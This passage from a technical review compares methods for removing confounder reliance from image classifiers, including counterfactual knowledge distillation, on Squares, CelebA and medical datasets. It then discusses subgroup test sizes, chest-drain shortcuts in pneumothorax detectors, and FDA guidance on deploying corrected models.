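3. Ask a teacher whether each edited image really belongs to the new class.
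4. If it doesn't, add it to the data under its original class. Discard the edits that really did change the class.
5. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the enlarged data for up to 20 epochs, and keep the version with the highest feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher accepts.

Without the diffusion model, step 2 would tend to produce adversarial examples, in which almost invisible noise flips the decision but reveals nothing about the features the classifier uses. The 2023 version continued each edit until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class, because an image at the boundary between the classes does little to move that boundary.

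The added images help because they can balance the groups. A symmetric training set has 392 majority and 8 minority images in each class. If one of the four edits of every image changes only the confounder, the 392 majority images produce 392 new minority images, and the 8 minority images produce 8 new majority images. Both groups then have 400 images, and the confounder no longer predicts the class. If two edits per image changed only the confounder, the groups would have 408 and 792 images, and the link between confounder and class would be reversed. Delzer and Bender don't report how close their data came to balance.

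The new minority images are also about as varied as the majority images they come from, so they are much harder to memorise than eight originals sampled repeatedly. Because CFKD makes these images from the majority group, it can work even when a minority group is empty, as Bender and colleagues found on Squares and Smiling in 2025. None of the other four methods could run on those data.

### Where CFKD won and where it failed

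The table compares CFKD with the best result that any of the other four methods reached using true group labels.

| Dataset version | Best other AGA (%) | CFKD AGA (%) | Best other WGA (%) | CFKD WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 79.6 | 94.5 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.4 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 68.7 | 79.6 | 34.1 | 51.2 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 80.5 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
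| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 74.5 | 79.1 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 78.6 | 87.2 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 81.3 | 78.7 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 82.7 | 83.9 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest AGA on six of the nine versions. It was also the only method to improve CelebA Blond by more than a few points, with gains of 6.4 and 11.0. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on only four versions.

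All its clear wins were on Squares and CelebA. It came first on only one of the three medical versions, Follicles, and the test set there was too small to resolve its 1.2-point lead. This qualifies the study's main result, because the study set out to imitate medical conditions.

The result on symmetric Squares also helps to explain why DFR did so badly there. CFKD and DFR both retrained only the last layer of the same network, but CFKD reached 94.5% and DFR only 52.1%, so the network's features were good enough. DFR lacked minority images that the model had not already memorised. This counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that retraining only the last layer may not be enough when the features are simple, because earlier layers may separate them better.

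On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left AGA at 75.4% and lowered WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited images and found nothing obviously wrong. Some edits changed the cells and others mainly changed the colour cast, as they should. But nobody can say what a perfect edit of a tissue slide would look like, so the researchers could not find the fault or tell which setting to change. The model could still be corrected, since DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC all reached at least 81% on this dataset with true labels.

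The quality of the edits matters a great deal. Delzer and Bender used a generator called Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). It follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, limits each edit to one feature, and makes each new edit of an image change something different from the earlier ones. Bender and colleagues swapped in three older generators (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) and measured AGA, in percent, on the symmetric datasets:

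| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE worked on all three, and two of the others made the Camelyon17 model worse. A team applying CFKD to a new kind of image would need SCE to work there too.

CFKD also took the longest to run. P-ClArC took a minute or two to retrain a model, and Group DRO took at most two hours. CFKD has to train a diffusion model and then generate about 4,000 edited images, so Delzer and Bender could not search its settings as thoroughly as those of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

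### What the teacher contributes

Delzer and Bender trained their teacher, a network standing in for an expert, on data with groups of equal size. Building such a dataset takes group labels, or some other way of breaking the link between confounder and class. CFKD never receives a group label, but its teacher supplies much of the information those labels would provide. Bender and colleagues (2023) call such a teacher unsuitable for real use, because anyone who had the better data should train the classifier on them directly.

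Two controls in the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues confirm that the gains come from the teacher's judgements. When the teacher answered at random, a model trained on Squares did no better than chance. When the researchers used the same diffusion model to vary the training images without a teacher, AGA did not change on Blond, Camelyon17 or Follicles, and rose by only 4 points on Squares and 12 on Smiling.

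CFKD also improved models when the confounder was unrelated to the class in the training data, so there was no designated bias to remove. The researchers attribute this to the teacher passing on knowledge about other confounders, but the teacher may instead have learned the task better from its own data. RR-ClArC improved the models about as much in this case after a long search over its settings, so such gains can come without a teacher.

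Some evidence suggests that people can do the teacher's job. On Squares, with a much weaker link than in the main experiments, a human teacher clearly improved the model, though less than the network teacher did. In 2023, human and network teachers gave similar results on celebrity photographs whose brightness predicted hair colour. A human teacher also corrected a follicle model over three rounds of 100 edits each. Afterwards, the edits changed the granulosa cells instead of the size, but the researchers had no unbiased test data to measure the improvement. Judging brightness or hair colour takes no training, but nobody has yet measured how well CFKD works when a pathologist judges edited tissue slides, some of which may look unlike any the pathologist has seen.

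At five seconds per image, judging 4,000 edited images would take more than five and a half hours, while labelling the confounder on all 1,000 originals would take less than an hour and a half. But the CFKD teacher only has to know the task, whereas an annotator has to know what the confounder is. When a team already knows its confounder, labelling it by hand is probably the better use of an expert's time.

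### Whether the comparison was fair

Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, created CFKD and led the work on SCE. This is no reason to doubt the numbers, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The 2025 paper isn't one, because Delzer is also among its authors and its CFKD scores are identical to the 2026 study's on all five datasets it covers.

Two of the study's choices put the older methods at a disadvantage. DFR had no held-out images, and Group DRO started from a trained model whose training loss was often so close to zero that Group DRO had little left to correct. The results therefore show how well these methods repair an existing model using only its original data, not how well they work in general.

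DFR's scores also depend heavily on details that neither paper explains. On Follicles it reached 73.3% in the 2025 paper and 82.7% in the 2026 study, and on symmetric Camelyon17 it reached 71.9% and 63.2%, respectively. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods.

Other choices worked against CFKD. It ran for a single round with default settings, while the settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC were searched extensively using the true group labels of the validation images, which CFKD was not given. But the defaults came from earlier work on images that included watermarked celebrity photographs and follicles, so they may have suited these datasets better than they would suit new ones.

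A better starting network also shrinks CFKD's lead. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue slides. When they trained only a new last layer on UNI's features, the uncorrected model reached 70.6%, DFR 73.6% and CFKD 75.2%. When they also fine-tuned UNI, the figures were 67.9%, 68.3% and 70.6%. CFKD still came first both times, but by about two points, compared with nearly seven when the network started from random weights.

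### Two other methods without group labels

The losses from inferred labels are smaller on the standard benchmarks than in Delzer and Bender's study. In *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) train a deliberately biased model, retrain it on the samples it classifies most confidently, and use it to infer labels. With these labels instead of the true ones, DFR's worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell from 92.9% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 85.9% on CelebA. In Delzer and Bender's study, the average loss of WGA with SpRAy labels over the five versions ranged from 2.5 points for Group DRO to 10.9 for P-ClArC. Waterbirds has about six times as many training images as their resampled datasets, and CelebA has about 200 times as many.

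For the correction itself, Zhao and Zhang use a formula with nothing to tune. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of training samples of class $j$ that the biased model assigns to class $i$, $P_{ij}$ their share of class $j$, and $q_i$ the share of all samples that the biased model assigns to class $i$. Each of these samples then gets the weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{q_i}{P_{ij}\,M_{ij}}.$$

This goes well beyond balancing the groups. If inference were perfect, a minority image in one of Delzer and Bender's symmetric training sets would have a weight of $0.5/(0.02\cdot 8)\approx 3.1$ and a majority image $0.5/(0.98\cdot 392)\approx 0.0013$. Training would draw each minority image about 2,400 times as often as a majority image, compared with 49 times under ordinary balancing. The eight minority images would make up 98% of the draws from their class, which would reverse the link between confounder and class.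 Zhao and Zhang defend strong weights because they consider majority groups more varied, so that equal shares are not enough. That may be right with hundreds of minority images, but a network would almost certainly memorise them if there were only eight.

The weights work well on the benchmarks. One benchmark uses coloured digits in ten classes, and only 0.5% of its training images break the link between colour and digit. Accuracy on unbiased test images was 35.2% with ordinary training, 63.1% with Group DRO and true labels, and 89.0% with this method. Zhao and Zhang warn that the method may work less well when the biased model's mistakes do not follow the confounder, and they give CelebA, which has a single minority group, as a possible example.

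In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues use neither group labels nor reweighting. They cluster each class by the activations of an early layer, where they found attributes such as gender easiest to detect. They train the network so that all clusters of a class have similar activations in that layer, and so that these activations resemble those of the whole class in the last layer. If the clusters differ mainly in a confounder, this removes the differences that the confounder causes.

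The cluster-based method of Bayasi and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.3% to 87.8%, compared with 85.3% for Group DRO with true labels. On photographs of skin conditions, with skin tone as the confounder, it raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 59.2%, compared with 56.1% for Group DRO. When they replaced the clusters with the true groups, worst-group accuracy improved by only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and fell by 4.5 points on the skin photographs. They suggest that the skin-tone labels are noisy and that clusters pick up finer differences. The number of clusters depends on a threshold that they tuned separately for each task, so the method may be harder to apply without group-labelled data to check the result.

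### Removing one confounder can strengthen another

A correction that works on one confounder can make a model rely more on others. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) uses linear models with more features than training examples to explain why. In such models, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

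In one of their examples, the target is $y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$, where the $z$ are causal features. There are two confounders, $s_1=z_1-3z_2$ and $s_2=z_1-3z_3$. The only training example has $z=(1,0,0)$, so $s_1=s_2=1$ and $y=2$. The smallest weights that fit it are:

| Features available | Weight of $z_1$ | Weight of $s_1$ | Weight of $s_2$ | Resulting prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal features, $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | $2z_1-2z_2-2z_3$ |
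| Causal features and $s_2$ | 1 | – | 1 | $2z_1-3z_3$ |
| Causal features only | 2 | – | – | $2z_1$ |

Removing $s_1$ raises the weight of $s_2$ from 2/3 to 1, because the remaining features have to make up for its contribution. The model improves on inputs that vary in $z_2$, where its coefficient moves from −2 to 0 (the correct value is 2), but gets worse on inputs that vary in $z_3$, where its coefficient moves from −2 to −3. Whether the correction helps overall depends on which inputs the model is later used on.

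Khani and Liang found the same effect in a neural network trained on CelebA, where removing hair colour as a confounder made the model less robust to whether the person wore earrings. They also prove that removing a confounder can raise the error even if it is unrelated to the target in both training and test data. To address this, they train a model that uses the confounder, apply it to label unlabelled examples, and train a second model on those examples without access to the confounder. In their experiments, the second model was about as accurate on average as the first and did not depend on the confounder.

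On UrbanCars, with its two confounders, Just Train Twice likewise reduced the reliance on one and increased the reliance on the other. The figures that Zhao and Zhang list show how many points of accuracy a model loses when the background, the object beside the car, or both are unusual:

| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
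| Just Train Twice | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Group DRO (true labels for both) | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Zhao and Zhang | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

Zhao and Zhang's method reduced all three losses, so the trade-off among them is avoidable, at least on a benchmark whose confounders a biased model easily picks up. However, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 97.6% to 93.0%.

Delzer and Bender's results can't show whether their corrections had this side effect, because they divided each test set by only one confounder. The black bars in Camelyon17 and the background colours in CelebA Blond are plausible second confounders. If suppressing gender made a model rely more on the background, AGA might fall, or rise less than it should, but the four group accuracies wouldn't show why. CFKD should be less prone to this problem, because SCE looks for several ways to flip each decision and the teacher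 can reject any of them. Bender and colleagues present this as one of its main advantages, but their comparisons also designate only one confounder in each dataset.

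## Deciding whether to deploy a corrected model

Delzer and Bender could measure what each correction achieved because most of their test sets were large and all had known groups. A hospital or company with a corrected model rarely has such a test set. The evidence it should collect before using the model depends mainly on how much it knows about the confounder.

### Four situations

| What the team knows | Feasible correction | Evidence that would justify use | What the team can then claim |
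|---|---|---|---|
| The confounder, with labels | Any method whose label requirements the data meet | Adequate accuracy in every group, on enough new cases | The model's accuracy in each group, under the conditions tested |
| The confounder, without labels | The same methods, after labelling part of the data or predicting the labels | The same, with test labels that a person has checked | The same |
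| Only a suspicion | None until a test confirms the suspicion | A measurement of how much the suspected feature changes the model's answers | An upper limit on the effect of that one feature |
| Nothing specific | More varied training data, or group inference as a gamble | Adequate accuracy at several new sites, and in a trial run that does not affect decisions | Accuracy on cases like those tested |

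A team with few labels should reserve them for testing first. A model trained with wrong labels may still be good, as some of the SpRAy results showed, but wrong labels in the test set make the accuracy figures wrong.

A team that only suspects a confounder should test for it before correcting anything, because suppressing a valid feature makes the model worse. It should also decide beforehand how large an effect it would tolerate, because with enough images almost any feature will have some effect. If the effect exceeds that limit, the team has a known confounder and can start labelling.

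In the fourth situation, inputs and class labels alone cannot identify the confounder, so a team that infers groups relies on an assumption it can't check. The team can still test the resulting model at new sites. Good results there would justify using the model at similar sites, but they would not show that it is free of confounders.

### How many test cases a group needs

Suppose a model classifies a share $a$ of a group correctly. To estimate $a$ to within a margin $e$ at 95% confidence, a team needs about

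$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{e^2}$$

cases from that group. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 5 points, this is 138 cases. If the group makes up 1% of all cases, the team has to go through about 13,800 random ones to find them.

Estimating the difference between two groups to within 5 points takes more cases, about 277 from each group. Being 95% confident that the estimates for all four groups are within that margin takes about 225 cases per group. Several images of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. The NIH chest X-ray collection has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four per patient. If the model's errors on one patient's images have a correlation of 0.5, about 320 such images give the same precision as 138 independent ones.

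A weaker claim needs fewer cases. If a model gets 29 out of 29 right, the team can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 90%. But a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 29 right less than a quarter of the time.

Targeted collection reduces the number of images annotators have to check. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses an NIH test set in which 973 of 25,596 images show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) without a chest drain. Finding 138 of these means checking about 3,600 random images, but only about 380 if annotators check only images labeled as pneumothorax.

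Another site may have more of the rare group. If that group makes up 20% of the cases there, 690 randomly chosen cases are enough. Testing at new sites also exposes confounders that come from one hospital's scanner or staining. It is less useful for exposing chest drains as a confounder, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs.

Controlled edits avoid the search altogether, since a team can take common images and change only the confounder. They also make comparisons more precise because each image serves as its own control. If the edit changes the model's answer in a share $d$ of the images, and these changes raise or lower accuracy by $\Delta$ overall, the team needs about

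$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{e^2}$$

images. With $d=0.1$ and $\Delta$ close to zero, 154 images are enough, compared with 277 from each of two separate groups. However, this measures the confounder's influence and not the accuracy on real minority cases. Erasing the drain from a treated patient's X-ray leaves a lung that has already had treatment, which may look quite different from an untreated one.

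### Pneumothorax detectors and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, started in the fourth situation, with a network trained on the NIH images and no particular confounder in mind. A radiologist looked through the network's errors, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains.

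The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80% of the test pneumothoraces, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients already treated. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can be life-threatening if untreated.

The confounder was now known, but drain labels existed only for validation and test images of sick patients. This ruled out Group DRO, reweighting and DFR. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC were still possible because they can work with labels for sick patients alone.

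Any images the team uses for correction are no longer available for testing. One widely used split has 204 validation images of pneumothoraces without a drain. If the model's accuracy on these images is near 90%, testing on all 204 would estimate it to within about 4 percentage points, and testing on half would estimate it to within about 6. The team would learn what share of untreated pneumothoraces the model detects, but not how often it raises a false alarm for someone who has a drain but no pneumothorax.

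Several teams have filled this gap with a second network that detects drains. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. However, its test images came from NEATX, whose annotations cover only patients with pneumothorax, according to Pedersen and colleagues. The result therefore doesn't show how well the detector works on patients without pneumothorax, whose labels are missing.

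The automatic labels that Pedersen and colleagues used marked a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax, or 46%, which seems implausibly high. The labels also missed drains. Of five images that the researchers singled out, three showed a small drain despite a "no drain" label. Five hand-picked images can't give an error rate, but they show that the labels need checking.

Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sick patients have a drain, and the model detects 95% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 60% of those without. If the drain detector misses 10% of the drains, 80 treated patients end up among the 200 untreated ones. The measured detection rate in this mixed group is

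$$\frac{0.60\cdot200+0.95\cdot80}{280}=70\%,$$

ten points higher than the true rate for untreated patients.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on pneumothorax with and without drains. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains. The researchers write in their abstract that all six did better with drains, but they exclude CXR-CLIP from that finding in their results. On another dataset, CXR-CLIP's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it may have had little accuracy to lose.

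Such a gap doesn't prove that a model uses the drain, because treated and untreated cases may differ in other ways. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for comparisons between demographic groups, and addresses it by sampling the same mix of findings and labels from each group. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence about drains. The models it tested were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax.

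Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of the six models. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap may be a poor measure of reliance on drains, because they appear to have compared sick and healthy patients within each group, and a drain can't help to rank patients who all have one.

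The more revealing test compares sick patients without drains to healthy patients with them. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran it on a network trained on data in which 75% of the sick patients had a drain and most healthy ones did not. The AUC was 0.23, meaning the network usually gave the healthy patient the higher score. When the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, the AUC was 0.995.

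They corrected this without retraining the network, by adjusting its scores separately for patients with and without drains. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ that was sick in the training data, a score $r$ becomes

$$r'=\frac{r/\pi_g}{r/\pi_g+(1-r)/(1-\pi_g)},$$

which is the score it would have had if half of the group had been sick. Suppose 75% of the patients with a drain were sick and 25% of those without. A healthy patient with a drain who scored 0.70 now gets 0.44, and an untreated patient who scored 0.40 gets 0.67, so the untreated patient moves ahead. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted the adjustment to validation data from each group.

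Both AUCs were 0.73 after the adjustment, so the network had learned something about the lung itself. But the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test set also had only 100 images, or 25 per group, so the AUCs are uncertain by about 0.14 either way. The results strongly suggest that the correction works, but give little reason to think the model is fit for finding untreated pneumothoraces.

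### Why an empty search proves little

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also checked whether an algorithm could have found the drains. They clustered the network's internal features for the pneumothorax images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so anyone looking at both would probably have noticed the difference.

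The same procedure failed on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The AUC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so the clusters barely revealed a weakness the researchers already knew about.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason why clustering can fail. Training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its features may not reflect a difference in image quality that still affects its accuracy. Comparing groups by recorded attributes won't reveal the difference either if nobody recorded it.

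A search can also find nothing because the data contain no exceptions. If every sick patient in the training and validation data had a drain and no healthy one did, a model that used only the drain would make no errors, so a tool that looks for errors would find nothing. Even when exceptions exist, the sample may be too small to include any. If 1% of cases are exceptions, a random sample of 200 validation images has a 13% chance of containing none.

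To see how little an empty result changes, suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model relies on an unknown confounder. Domino found the failing slice in 36% of its test cases. If a tool has this success rate and never raises a false alarm, an empty result lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.5\cdot0.64}{0.5\cdot0.64+0.5}\approx39\%.$$

The real reduction is probably smaller, since tools do raise false alarms and most tests of them use confounders that are already known.

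### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit. The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the coming year.

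The FDA warns in its draft that a confounder is hard to detect when the validation data contain it too. It therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and says that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors".

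Subgroups need enough cases for statistical power only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. Otherwise, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients. A manufacturer could claim that its product detects pneumothorax, make no separate claim about patients without drains, and test far fewer than 138 such patients. Testing at three sites might not reveal the problem either, if all three X-ray many patients after inserting the drain. Reviewers could cite the draft to ask about drains, but someone would first have to recognize that drains might matter.

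The FDA allows manufacturers to use synthetic data, presumably including edited images, if they explain how they made the data and why it suits the purpose. Its expectations for generative AI devices are less settled. In August 2026, it sought views in a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### Restricting use, monitoring and not deploying

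A team can limit a model's use to the conditions it has tested. The FDA draft notes that poor performance in a subgroup may narrow the population for which a device is suitable. For the pneumothorax detector, limiting use to patients with drains would give the best accuracy but almost no benefit. Limiting it to patients without drains makes more sense, since drains could no longer mislead the model about who is sick. The model scores these patients too low, so the team would have to set a new threshold for them and test the model on them. It would also need a reliable way to exclude patients with drains.

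The harm from an error also depends on how people use the model's output. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, a pneumothorax missed by the model may do little harm. If the output determines which images the radiologist reads first, the same error could delay treatment for the patients who need it most.

Monitoring after release can catch changes that no earlier test covered, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The FDA draft recommends that manufacturers have a monitoring plan, although the agency generally doesn't require one for devices it clears as equivalent to an existing product. Manufacturers can also plan expected model updates in advance, as described in the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

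Rare groups are as hard to monitor as they are to test. Suppose a hospital sees 20 untreated pneumothoraces a month, and the model's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%. An alarm set to go off at four or more misses a month would catch the drop in 59% of months, but it would also go off in 13% of months when nothing had changed. Collecting 138 cases would take seven months. To count the misses, someone also has to check the images that the model passed as normal. Without waiting for diagnoses, the hospital can track how often drains appear and how the model's scores differ with and without them, but these figures do not measure accuracy.

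Not deploying is the right decision when the model's accuracy in an important group is below that of current practice, or when the team can't measure that accuracy and an error could cause serious harm. On the three medical dataset versions in Delzer and Bender's study, no corrected model classified more than 76% of its worst group correctly, even with true group labels. A team with only the ten minority images per class of a symmetric dataset could not have measured that accuracy to within 25 percentage points, even by using all ten for testing. Such a team would do better to collect more minority cases than to try another correction.
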